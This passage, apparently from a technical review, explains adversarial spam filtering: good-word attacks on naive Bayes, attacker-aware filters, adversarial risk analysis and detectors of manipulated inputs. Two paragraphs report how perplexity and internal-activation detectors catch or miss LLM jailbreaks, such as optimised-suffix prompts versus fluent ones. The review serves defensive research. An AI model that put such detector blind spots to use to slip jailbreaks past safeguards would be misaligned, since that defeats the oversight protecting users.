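All four end up as the same message, so P_A({A,B}|+) is 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025 = 1.1025. Log odds of −1 mean that, before any attack, this message was about 2.72 times as probable in legitimate mail as in spam. P({A,B}|−) is therefore 0.0025 × 2.72, or about 0.0068. With equal class priors, the two probabilities that the defender wants are:

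P(spam | x′) = 1.1025 / (1.1025 + 0.0068) ≈ 99.4%

P(manipulated | x′) = 1.1 / (1.1025 + 0.0068) ≈ 99.2%

The second calculation leaves out the 0.0025 for spam that contained both words from the start. Plain naive Bayes gives the same message a 26.9% probability of being spam and delivers it.

The estimate changes so much because m is 400 times as common in spam as the version that naturally contains both A and B. When the spammer disguises every copy of m in the same way, all of m's probability moves to the disguised version, which few legitimate senders would write. A more predictable disguise is therefore stronger evidence of spam.

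The filter then applies the usual decision rule, with P_A(x′|+) in place of P(x′|+).

If the filter raises the probability of one message given spam, it must lower the probability of another. Suppose that m arrives with none of the three words. An optimal spammer would have spent two units on disguising it, so P_A(m|+) is zero and the filter treats m as innocent. This helps legitimate senders whose mail happens to look like spam, and Dalvi and colleagues remark that the spammer's manipulations can therefore reduce the number of false positives.

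### Which originals can the filter skip?

A message with 20 good words has about a million possible originals, one for each set of words the spammer might have added. It would take far too long to check whether the optimal attack would turn each one into the received message. Dalvi and colleagues prove two results that shorten the search.

Lemma 5.1 states that every change in a minimum cost camouflage is necessary. If the spammer could undo one change and still get past naive Bayes, the disguise would not have been the cheapest. The filter can therefore test the words in a message one at a time. Taking a word out raises the log odds by the amount that adding it lowered them, and the word can be part of an optimal attack only if

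log odds of x′ + drop from the word > threshold

In the message with A and B, removing either word raises the log odds from −1 to +1, so both words pass the test. The filter can ignore any word that fails.

Theorem 5.2 concerns original messages that already contain part of the disguise. If the cheapest disguise for m adds A and B, then the cheapest disguise for m with A already added is to add B. The proof uses the fifth assumption. If m with A had a cheaper disguise, the spammer could add A to m and then apply that disguise. The total cost would be lower than that of the cheapest disguise for m, which is a contradiction.

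This result lets the filter discard whole groups of originals. Suppose removing one word from x′ produces a message that the spammer would not have turned into x′. Then the spammer would not have produced x′ from any other original that lacks that word. The filter has to consider only combinations of words that each pass this check on their own.

Even these combinations may be numerous, so Dalvi and colleagues derive bounds on the sum. The lower bound includes only originals that differ from x′ in a single feature, and the upper bound includes every combination of the remaining changes. In the example, the originals that differ by one word give a lower bound of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, and all the combinations give an upper bound of 1.1, which is also the exact value.

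If the lower bound is high enough to justify blocking the message, the filter can block it without calculating the rest. For the message with A and B, the lower bound gives a spam probability of 93.8%. If even the upper bound is too low to justify blocking, the filter can deliver the message. In the experiments, the lower bound alone worked well. The filter took less than 5 milliseconds per message on average, whereas calculating the spammer's attack took about 500 milliseconds when the spammer's penalty for each word depended on its length.

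### One word too many

If the spammer also adds C, the log odds fall to −2.5. Removing A or B would raise them only to −0.5, and removing C would raise them to −1. All three words fail the test in Lemma 5.1, so no optimal attack leads to this message. The sum then contains only the small probability that a spam message had all three words from the start, so the filter gives the same result as plain naive Bayes. It assigns the message a 7.6% probability of being spam and lets it through.

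Dalvi and colleagues do not discuss this weakness, but it follows from their lemma. A spammer who only adds words is safe once the log odds are below the threshold by at least the amount that the strongest good word in the message lowers them. In the example, that margin is 2, and the third word provides it for one extra unit of cost. The spammer still profits by 17 units, compared with 18 for a successful optimal attack on plain naive Bayes.

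Spam that the spammer has altered too little gets through as well. The spam probabilities from the two filters for four versions of the message are:

| Message received | Plain naive Bayes | Filter that expects the optimal attack |
|---|---|---|
| m | 95.3% | 0% |
| m with A | 73.1% | 0% |
| m with A and B | 26.9% | 99.4% |
| m with A, B and C | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The second filter blocks only the version of m that it predicts. A perfectly informed attacker would know that the defender had switched filters and would send m unaltered.

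Ties between attacks cause a similar problem. B and C together cost the same as A and B, and also get m past naive Bayes. Suppose the defender expects the spammer to prefer A to B whenever the two are equally good. Then no optimal attack produces the message with B and C, the filter gives it a 37.8% probability of being spam, and the spammer evades detection at no extra cost. The proof of Theorem 5.2 treats the lowest-cost disguise as unique, so it does not address this case. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) favours pessimistic bilevel models partly because they allow for such ties.

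A spammer has good reason to change more than necessary, because a defender can easily stop attacks that only just cross the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, and so they model an attacker who pushes the score as far towards the innocent side as a fixed budget of changes allows. With a budget of 20 words, such an attacker would not stop at A and B. *Wild Patterns* rejects as a misconception the idea that adversarial inputs should be minimally altered. Minimal changes help measure how sensitive a classifier is, but for a security test it is more reasonable to assume that the attacker wants the classifier to be confidently wrong.

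A spammer who cannot see the filter's scores also doesn't know when to stop adding words. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek simulated spammers who choose good words without feedback from the filter. They trained two filters on messages labelled by Hotmail users, and ranked words by how much more often they occurred in ordinary English text than in spam. With the best list for each filter, a spammer needed about 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and about 149 to get it past a maximum entropy filter, another linear classifier. A spammer who appends the same list to every message will push some far past the threshold and leave others short of it.

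### The results on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter on Ling-Spam, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues had also used. It contains 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They divided the collection into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The defender gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message delivered, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked.

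The simulated spammer gains 20 for each spam message delivered and can alter messages in one of three ways. In the first scenario, the spammer adds words at one unit each. In the second, the cost is 0.1 units per character. In the third, the spammer replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, at one unit per replacement. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the filters made the following errors:

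| Attack | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked by naive Bayes | Legitimate mail blocked by the aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported | 2 | not reported |
| Words added, equal cost | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Words added, cost by length | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Adding words defeated naive Bayes completely. Against the same attack, the aware filter missed one fewer spam message than naive Bayes missed on clean data, and it blocked no legitimate mail. Replacing words with synonyms is a weaker attack on naive Bayes, since a word may have no suitable synonym, but it was the most effective attack against the aware filter.

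The penalty for false positives made little difference to this pattern. At a penalty of 1,000, the aware filter missed 164 spam messages under word addition, compared with 165 for naive Bayes on clean data. The counts imply an average utility per message of about 0.89 for the aware filter, out of a maximum of 1, and about 0.32 for naive Bayes. On a second collection, in which more than half of the messages were spam, naive Bayes had a negative average utility under attack.

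The filters also still worked when the mail itself changed. When Dalvi and colleagues trained them on Ling-Spam and tested them on the second collection, they performed only marginally worse than when trained on the second collection.

### Why the test favours the defence

The simulated spammer uses the same algorithm, costs and payoffs that the aware filter assumes, and attacks the naive Bayes model on which that filter is based, so the third assumption is true by construction. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) observe in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters* that the problem becomes trivial if the defender knows exactly how the spammer alters messages, because the defender could recover the originals and classify those. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues can't always identify the original, since several originals can lead to the same message,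 but every alteration it meets is one that its model predicts.

The spammer attacks a filter that the defender no longer uses. The spammer never adds an unnecessary word, sends a plain message to see what happens, or learns from the result. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) similarly note that each player in this model can adapt only once.

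Dalvi and colleagues do not report testing the aware filter on unaltered spam, but their published counts and the formula for P_A(x′|+) imply that it would have let through at least 387 of the 481 spam messages, or 80%. Naive Bayes caught those 387 on clean data, and the word-adding spammer got all of them past it by disguising them. The aware filter assumes that the spammer will always use such a disguise, so it assigns zero probability of being spam to any of these messages that arrives without one.

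In practice, a provider receives mail both from spammers who adapt to the filter and from spammers who do not. A defender could run plain naive Bayes alongside the aware filter and block any message that either one blocks. This would catch the unaltered spam again, but it would also bring back the false positives that the aware filter removed, and the message with A, B and C would still get through.

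Naveiro and colleagues tested a milder departure from the assumptions. They built a filter that takes the attacker's beliefs as known, like the one Dalvi and colleagues propose. They then gave the simulated attacker different beliefs about how likely the filter was to catch each message. The filter performed worse as those beliefs moved further from the assumed values.

Ling-Spam is also an imperfect sample of ordinary mail. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, which describes how the collection was built, reports that the legitimate messages are more focused on a single topic than most people's mail. But they are more varied than one might expect, and include job advertisements, software announcements and angry replies. All of the spam came from one person's inbox. These features affect how far the error rates apply elsewhere, but they matter less than the fact that the simulated spammer does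 exactly what the defender predicts.

### Why the repeated game never settles

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep adapting. The spammer now faces the aware filter, which is more complicated than naive Bayes, so the optimal attack on it would be much harder to calculate. They simplify the problem by letting the spammer train a new naive Bayes model on the aware filter's verdicts and attack that model instead. This substitute performed very similarly to the real filter. The defender then builds a new aware filter on the assumption that the spammer is attacking the substitute, and the process repeats.

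The aware filter outperformed naive Bayes in every round when the spammer could add words, and its advantage was greatest at a penalty of 1,000. But the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's average utility alternated between two values.

The spammer cycles through the same words because both sides keep relearning which words are good. In the first round, the spammer adds the best good words, say A and B, to a large share of the spam. The filter catches most of these messages and labels them as spam. In the next naive Bayes model, A and B are common in spam, so they no longer help a message look innocent, and the spammer switches to other words. A and B then disappear from spam but remain as common in legitimate mail as before, so they count as good words again in the following model, and the spammer returns to them.

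Retraining on the latest attack therefore makes the previous attack work again. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) calls this way of playing "forward myopic", since each side responds to the other's last move without considering what will follow. A defender who remembered earlier rounds could keep treating A and B as suspicious, but would then block more legitimate mail that contains them.

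Dalvi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. Calculating the equilibrium requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side has in practice.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, show that the same instability occurs beyond spam filtering and naive Bayes. In their game, the attacker can move each input a limited distance, with a small penalty for doing so. The best attack pushes inputs that are near the boundary across it and leaves the others alone. The vacated region then contains almost only inputs from the other class, so the defender's best response is to assign the region to that class. Once the defender does this, the original attack is no longer optimal. Pinot and colleagues prove that no fixed classifier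 and fixed attack in this game are best responses to each other. The message m in the example lies in such a vacated region, and it becomes safe to send because the defender believes that nobody would send it.

The defender can escape the cycle by becoming less predictable. Dritsoula and colleagues calculate the equilibria of a game in which the attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the penalty for being detected. They find that the defender must choose the classifier at random from a small set of simple rules, each of which flags any behaviour that would benefit an attacker by more than a certain amount. The attacker's best strategy is to imitate normal users, but only in the behaviours that benefit the attacker most, choosing each in proportion to how often normal users do it.

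## What if the defender is unsure what the attacker knows and wants?

Dalvi and colleagues' filter lets through the message with words A, B and C because it gives full weight to one predicted disguise and no weight to any other. That is reasonable only if the defender knows the spammer's costs, payoffs and beliefs. A defender who is unsure of them can instead assign a probability to every disguise. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender derives these probabilities by assigning probabilities to the attacker's possible goals, costs and beliefs and working out the attacker's best choice in each case.

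Adversarial risk analysis dates from 2009, and researchers have applied it to routing through a network where an opponent sets ambushes and to managing a shipowner's risk from pirates. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) present it in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* as an alternative to standard game theory. They criticise game theory for assuming that players know each other's beliefs and for recommending expensive protection against opponents who are often less ruthless and calculating than the theory assumes. Naveiro and colleagues applied the method to classifiers and named the result ACRA.

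### A weight for every possible original

ACRA keeps most of the calculation that Dalvi and colleagues introduced but changes the weights. Write π(x → x′) for the defender's probability that a spammer who starts with message x will send x′. The probability of receiving x′ from a spammer is then

P_A(x′|+) = Σ π(x → x′) P(x|+), summed over every x that the spammer could turn into x′

As with naive Bayes, the filter blocks x′ when the odds of spam exceed the ratio between the costs of the two errors:

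P_A(x′|+) P(+) / [P(x′|−) P(−)] > cost ratio

If every π is either 0 or 1, this is the filter of Dalvi and colleagues.

In the running example, if nobody disguises anything, the message with A, B and C is 0.000125 times as common in spam as m, the plain spam message. It is about 12 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, which gives 0.0015 on the same scale. If the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a spammer who starts with m adds all three words, this adds 0.1 to the spam side and raises the odds of spam to about 66 to 1. The filter then gives the message a 98.5% probability of being spam, up from 7.6%, and a 98.4% probability of having been manipulated.

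The 10% estimate does not have to be accurate. Any chance above about 0.14% makes the message more likely to be spam than not, because legitimate senders rarely write it. If blocking a legitimate message is nine times as bad as delivering spam, the chance has to exceed about 1.4% to justify blocking.

A full forecast covers every version that the spammer might send. The chances in this table are invented, and the last column counts only m as a possible original:

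| Message received | Forecast chance, starting from m | Spam probability if the defender expects only A and B | Spam probability with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 10% | 0% | 67% |
| m with A and B | 50% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| m with A and C | 15% | 37.8% | 97.3% |
| m with B and C | 15% | 37.8% | 97.3% |
| m with A, B and C | 10% | 7.6% | 98.5% |

A filter that blocks anything above 50% catches all five versions, while the earlier filter caught one. The undisguised message has the lowest probability of the five, because m is also fairly common in legitimate mail. A defender who sets the cost ratio at 9 would still deliver that message, because blocking it would require a probability above 90%.

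### Simulating the spammer's choice

Few defenders could say offhand how likely a spammer is to add three words instead of two. ACRA derives the figure from quantities that are easier to judge, by simulating the spammer's decision many times:

1. Draw a value for everything the defender is unsure about, including what a delivered message is worth to the spammer, what each change costs, and how likely the spammer thinks the filter is to block each version.
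2. Find the version with the highest expected payoff for the spammer, given those values.
3. Repeat this K times and count the results.

The estimate is the share of draws in which the best attack turns x into x′:

π(x → x′) ≈ (number of draws in which the best attack on x produces x′) / K

In the running example, delivery is worth 20 to the spammer and each added word subtracts 1. If the spammer thinks the filter will block a version with probability p, its expected payoff is 20(1 − p) minus the number of added words. Suppose that in one draw the spammer puts the chance of a block at 10% with A and B, and at 2% with all three words. The expected payoff is 18 − 2 = 16 with two words and 19.6 − 3 = 16.6 with three, so the spammer adds C. In another draw, the spammer puts the chance of a block at 4% with two words and 2% with three. The expected payoffs are now 17.2 and 16.6, so the spammer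 leaves C out. Adding C raises the expected payoff whenever the spammer thinks it lowers the chance of a block by more than five percentage points. If the three-word version has the highest expected payoff of all versions in 100 of 1,000 draws, the defender estimates a 10% chance that the spammer will send it.

ACRA relaxes only the assumption about what the defender knows, so the simulated spammer still makes the optimal attack in every draw. Adding C can be the best choice for a spammer who has to guess the threshold, even though it is wasteful for one who knows it.

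Adversarial risk analysis does not require an optimising attacker. Banks and colleagues note that an analyst can mix several kinds of opponent, for example by giving equal probability to one who plays an equilibrium, one who does not reason about the defender, and one who responds to a defender who does not reason about the attacker. A spam filter's forecast could include spammers who append the same word list to every message, though Naveiro and colleagues did not do this in their filter.

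Counting draws can miss rare attacks. An attack with a true probability of 0.14% has about a one in four chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws, and the filter would then give it a probability of zero. Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding one to the count of every attack when K is small, which keeps all the probabilities above zero.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The hardest value to draw is the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked. It depends on what the spammer thinks the filter does, and an alert spammer will expect the filter to account for disguises. The defender then has to consider what the spammer thinks the defender expects, and so on. According to Banks and colleagues, each further step in this reasoning requires the defender to assess another set of utilities and probabilities for both players.

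Psychologists and economists describe such reasoning by levels. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and so on. Plain naive Bayes is level 0, the spammer who disguises messages to beat it is level 1, and the filter of Dalvi and colleagues is level 2. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. They recommend that the defender stop at the level where it has no more information and use a non-informative prior there, meaning a distribution that favours no particular answer.

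Naveiro and colleagues stop early in their spam filter. For each version of a message, they add up the unweighted probabilities of all the spam that could have led to it and compare the total with the probability of an innocent sender writing it. This gives a rough probability r that the message is spam. They then draw the spammer's estimate from a distribution with mean r. A parameter k sets the variance as a share of the largest they allow, so a small k means the defender is nearly certain what the spammer believes.

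### Tests on Spambase

Naveiro and colleagues tested ACRA on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. They recorded which of 54 words each email contained. They trained on three quarters of the emails and tested on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. The simulated spammer could add at most one word to each spam message.

With k at 0.1 and both kinds of error counted equally, naive Bayes classified 76.1% of the attacked test mail correctly and missed half of the spam. ACRA classified 91.9% correctly, missing 17.7% of the spam and blocking 1.9% of the legitimate mail.

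Even under attack, ACRA did better than naive Bayes did on untouched mail, mainly because it blocked fewer legitimate messages. Like the gain from Dalvi and colleagues' filter, this gain depends on nearly all spammers disguising their mail, as they did in the simulation.

The defender in this test also had an unusually good model of the spammer. The simulated spammer gained 5 from a delivery and lost 0.5 for adding a word. The defender's distribution for the gain had a mean of exactly 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its distribution for the loss ran from 0.4 to 0.6. The defender also knew that the spammer would add at most one word. The 91.9% accuracy is therefore for a defender whose distributions were centred on the true values, and accuracy fell as Naveiro and colleagues increased k.

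Naveiro and colleagues made the test harder by giving the spammer beliefs that differed from the defender's assumptions. They compared ACRA with a filter that treats the spammer's beliefs as known. When the beliefs were close to the assumed ones, the two filters did about equally well, except that ACRA lost accuracy if it allowed for much more uncertainty than there was. When the beliefs were further off, ACRA did better. Its accuracy stayed above 89% when the spammer's beliefs came from the same family of distributions that ACRA uses, and above 87% when they were shifted by a uniformly random amount.

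This is the best evidence that admitting uncertainty helps, but it tested a convenient case, in which the spammer's beliefs varied both above and below the defender's assumed value. If all spammers overestimated the filter, the defender's distribution would be centred in the wrong place. A narrow distribution around a wrong value can mislead a filter almost as badly as treating that value as common knowledge. Making the distribution very wide reduces accuracy when the first guess was right.

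Naveiro and colleagues describe the spammer in their main test as a worst case because this spammer knows the true value of the probability that the defender can only estimate. This spammer is still not perfectly informed. A perfectly informed attacker would know how the finished filter classifies every version of a message and would send one that the filter delivers.

### How many originals can the filter consider?

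For each message, ACRA has to simulate K decisions for every possible original. If the spammer can change any of 54 words, there are 2⁵⁴ possible originals, about 18 quadrillion. If the spammer can add only one word, there are at most 55 possible originals, and if the spammer can add up to two, there are at most 1,486. Limiting the number of added words makes the calculation feasible, but a two-word limit leaves out spammers who add three or more.

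Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work further by sampling the possible originals. The filter can stop early if the running total is clearly high enough to block the message. When it sampled half of the originals, it typically took half as long, and its accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 91.9% when it used all of them. When it sampled a tenth, accuracy fell to 84.1% and the share of spam it missed rose to 37%.

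Using half of the originals, they also tested attacks with up to two added words on three collections of email:

| Collection | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, ACRA | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by ACRA | Legitimate mail blocked by ACRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% | 3.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% | 13.2% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% | 3.9% |

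ACRA is far better than naive Bayes on all three. On Enron-Spam it nevertheless blocks about one legitimate message in eight, which no email provider could accept. (Naive Bayes blocks more than one in four.)

### Sampling the originals

ACRA needs the probability of each original message in spam. Naive Bayes supplies this, but many other classifiers estimate only the probability of a class given the input. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, build their method on sampling instead. Given an input x′ that an attacker may have altered, the computer draws N plausible originals x₁ to x_N, and averages the classifier's output over them:

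P(malicious | x′) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ P(malicious | xₙ)

They draw the originals using approximate Bayesian computation, a technique for models that are easy to simulate but whose probabilities are hard to calculate. The computer picks an item from the clean data and simulates what an attacker would do with it, drawing the attacker's costs and beliefs as ACRA does. If the result is close enough to x′, the item counts as a plausible original. Otherwise, the computer discards it and tries again.

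For the message with A, B and C, most attempts fail. The computer may pick an unrelated message, or pick m and simulate a spammer who adds only A and B. It keeps m only in the attempts where the simulated spammer adds all three words, or a set close enough. A looser standard saves time, but it also accepts originals that would have led to a different message.

The sampling becomes impractical for inputs with many features, such as images, because almost no simulated attack comes close to the input received. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, say that approximate Bayesian computation scales poorly for this reason.

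### Moving the work into training

For large problems, Gallego and colleagues simulate attacks during training instead of at classification. They apply the attacks to the training examples, again treating the attacker's characteristics as uncertain, and train the classifier on the altered inputs. This resembles adversarial training, except that the attacks vary to reflect the defender's uncertainty about the attacker.

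Arce and colleagues combine both approaches in one framework. They describe the attacker by a channel, a probability distribution P(x′|x, θ) over altered inputs x′ given the original x and the classifier's parameters θ. The distribution can depend on θ to allow for an attacker who knows the classifier. The channel can be simple random noise, a standard attack with uncertain settings, a mixture of several attacks, or a neural network trained to imitate attacks.

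A defender who acts at the time of classification uses the channel to reason back from x′ to the original. In the simplest version, every training example xᵢ is a candidate, with weight

wᵢ = P(x′|xᵢ, θ) / Σₖ P(x′|xₖ, θ)

The filter then averages its predictions for the training examples using these weights. This requires keeping the entire training set available while the system runs. It also requires the probability of each attack, which the defender often cannot calculate for realistic attacks, even when they are easy to simulate.

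A defender who acts during training instead chooses parameters under which the correct label y is probable on average over the simulated attacks:

average of P(y|x′, θ) over x′ drawn from P(x′|x, θ)

If the channel puts all its probability on the single worst attack, and the defender uses a single best set of parameters, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can also protect against kinds of attack outside that distribution. That would ease the worry about wrong priors, since a forecast could be useful even if it left out the attack that occurs.

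This kind of training requires no model of how common each clean input is, and classification afterwards is fast. But the trained network classifies the altered input directly, so the defender loses ACRA's estimates of what the original input was and how likely it is that someone changed it.

### Games with several types of attacker

Game theorists can represent uncertainty about an opponent with a Bayesian game, in which the attacker belongs to one of several types, each with its own goals and costs, and the defender has a probability for each type. The standard version assumes that these probabilities are common knowledge, so a spammer would know how likely the defender thinks each type of spammer is. Banks and colleagues consider this unrealistic in security. Adversarial risk analysis avoids the assumption because it is used to advise only one side, so the defender's probabilities can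 remain private.

The distinction matters less if the attacker sees the defence before acting. Such an attacker has no need to guess what the defender believes, so the regress of beliefs disappears. Banks and colleagues show that the two methods then recommend the same choice. With τ for a type of attacker, π(τ) for its probability, and A*(C, τ) for that type's best response to classifier C, the rule is

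Choose C to minimise Σ π(τ) L(C, A*(C, τ)), summed over all types τ

This is the Stackelberg rule averaged over attacker types. In the earlier example of the tuned and the cautious filter, suppose the defender thinks that four out of five attackers want sales and will send the expected attack, while the fifth wants to cause harm and will send the other attack. The tuned filter has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 and the cautious filter has a loss of 4, so the defender deploys the tuned filter. The attacker here knows the classifier perfectly, and the defender is unsure only about the attacker's motives. The tuned filter is the best choice on average, but the defender still loses 10 if the attacker wants to cause harm.

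Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) studied such a game for regression, the prediction of a number instead of a class, in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*. The learner has a prior over the parameters of the adversary's goal, and they derived conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. Uniqueness matters for the same reason as in Brückner and Scheffer's simpler games.

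*A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) reports that computational difficulties had limited further use of these games. Before this work, quadratic costs, which grow with the square of an error or a change, were the only costs for which researchers knew that a unique equilibrium existed.

Classification is difficult here because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) describes the equilibrium classifiers in a way that avoids this growth, and illustrates it with a game based on real credit card data. This description also lets a defender start with little knowledge and update the classifier after each round of feedback. The defender's regret, the loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight,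 stays small however many possible inputs there are.

### Learning about the attacker from past attacks

Past attacks can also supply the probabilities in a forecast. The simplest method is to count. Banks and colleagues give the formula

probability of attack i = (αᵢ + nᵢ) / Σⱼ (αⱼ + nⱼ)

where nᵢ is the number of times the attacker has used attack i, and αᵢ is the weight that the defender gave it beforehand. Suppose a defender gives each of the five versions of m a weight of 1, and then finds 45 spam messages that started as m, 10 of them with all three words added. The probability of that disguise rises from 20% to 11/50, or 22%. Counting treats the attacker as someone who does not respond to the defence, so the figures may be out of date as soon as the filter changes.

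With a model of the attacker's reasons, a defender could predict how the attacker would respond to a new filter. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) tries to infer from observed attacks what the attacker believes about the classifier, which changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker wants. The method searches for an imagined attacker whose optimal attacks are closest to the observed ones.

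Choi and colleagues prove that for linear models, different combinations of attacker characteristics can explain the same attack. For any attack and any fixed values of two of the three characteristics, some value of the third makes the attack optimal. A spammer who adds "meeting" to every message may believe that the filter gives the word a large weight, or may find it easy to add.

The experiments support this. For linear models, the inferred attacker reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly, but on real data, the inferred characteristics were often further from the truth than the defender's initial guess. Attacks on models with curved boundaries revealed more, because the best change then differs from one input to another. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's aims and abilities almost exactly for such models. They had less success with the attacker's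 beliefs about the classifier. On artificial data with 12 features, the estimate closed only about half the gap between the initial guess and the truth, and using 5,000 observed attacks instead of 1,000 did not improve it.

A defender may not need the true explanation of an attacker's behavior. Choi and colleagues trained some models to resist the attacker they had inferred and others to resist the real one. When they inferred the attacker's beliefs, training against the inferred attacker gave 89% to 100% of the improvement gained by training against the real one. The improvement was modest, though. For the classifiers, even perfect knowledge of the attacker's beliefs raised the average probability of the correct class by 0.03 to 0.065.

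Two attackers who behave alike against today's filter may also respond differently when it changes. Suppose two spammers both add A, B and C to m. The first loses a lot with each extra word but adds all three because he is unsure of the threshold, while the second adds them because he loses almost nothing by doing so. If the defender makes the filter much stricter, the first may give up, while the second adds ten more words. The defender cannot tell from the attacks seen so far which response to expect.

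Choi and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the general form of the attacker's decision problem and has the original version of every attacked input. But a spam filter usually receives only the altered message. Its operator would have to reconstruct the original before learning anything about the spammer from the changes, and ACRA needs a model of the spammer to reconstruct it.

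## Can manipulation be detected without a model of the attacker?

ACRA can estimate the probability that a spammer altered a message only because the defender first models the spammer. Many detectors instead score an input by its own properties, such as how unusual it is or how much several classifiers disagree about it. The defender then doesn't have to guess the attacker's costs and beliefs, but the scores are not probabilities of manipulation.

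Sometimes the defender doesn't need that probability. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that adversarially trained neural networks correctly classify more than half of the altered images in one standard test. It therefore recommends rejecting inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong, whether or not anyone has altered them.

### What a low likelihood means

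A density test uses a model of ordinary inputs to estimate how probable each new input is, and flags the least probable ones. The defender might set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. The probability of manipulation depends on more than this:

P(manipulated | x) = P(x | manipulated) P(manipulated) / [P(x | manipulated) P(manipulated) + P(x | unaltered) P(unaltered)]

A density test estimates only P(x | unaltered). It leaves out how likely an attacker is to produce x and how common attacks are. In the running example, the message with A, B and C is rare in ordinary mail, and it was 98.4% likely to have been manipulated when the defender expected that disguise 10% of the time. An honest message about beekeeping may be just as rare, in which case the density test gives both messages the same score, even if no spammer would write the beekeeping message and the probability that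 it was manipulated is therefore zero.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that for continuous measurements, such as the brightness of a pixel, even a perfect model of ordinary inputs cannot guarantee that low density marks an unusual one. Density is probability per unit of measurement, so it depends on the scale. If a measurement x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout that range. If an engineer records x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9. The second input now looks nine times less ordinary than the first, though neither input has changed. The paper shows that, under weak conditions, some reversible change of scale gives all inputs the same density. This problem does not affect a filter that records only which words occur, because relabelling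 a countable set of messages leaves their probabilities unchanged.

High density can also be a poor sign that an input is normal. In a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie far from it. A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose log density is unusually high or low. Le Lan and Dinh show that this test also depends on the scale. Errors in the learned model make the test worse. In an experiment in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020), only about 40% of the samples from each learned model were typical of the true distribution, so a test based on one such model would accept many inputs it should flag.

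For text, a common likelihood test uses perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the words poorly. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tried it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce content it would normally refuse. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On three of the four language models they used, the test caught every prompt from one family of attacks, which add an optimised suffix to the request. Averaged over twelve families, it caught only 9% to 17%, because many jailbreaks are fluent.

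### Learning from altered examples

A defender can also train a second classifier to tell altered inputs from unaltered ones. Its score measures how closely an input resembles the altered training examples. This score is the probability of manipulation only if real attacks look like those examples and are as common as they were in training.

Suppose that half of the training inputs were altered and the detector gives a new input a 95% probability of having been altered, or odds of 19 to 1. If attackers alter only 1 in 10,000 real inputs, the odds fall to 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. A defender who knows the real frequency can correct for it, but correcting for attacks that look different from the training examples is harder. Choosing those examples therefore involves an implicit prediction of what the attacker will do.

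Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. One of their detectors, MTK, compares a language model's internal response to a prompt with its responses to 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. On Llama-3, with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, MTK caught 0.2% of the prompts with optimised suffixes. They then replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts built the same way. Detection of the suffix attack rose to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change made detection of the suffix attack slightly worse and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

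### When classifiers disagree

Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, look for manipulation in the votes of an ensemble, a group of classifiers trained on different random parts of the data and features. They used PDFrate, which detects malicious PDF files by having hundreds or thousands of decision trees vote on each document. If 950 of 1,000 trees agree, the verdict is probably right. If only 520 agree, the system answers "uncertain" instead of following the narrow majority.

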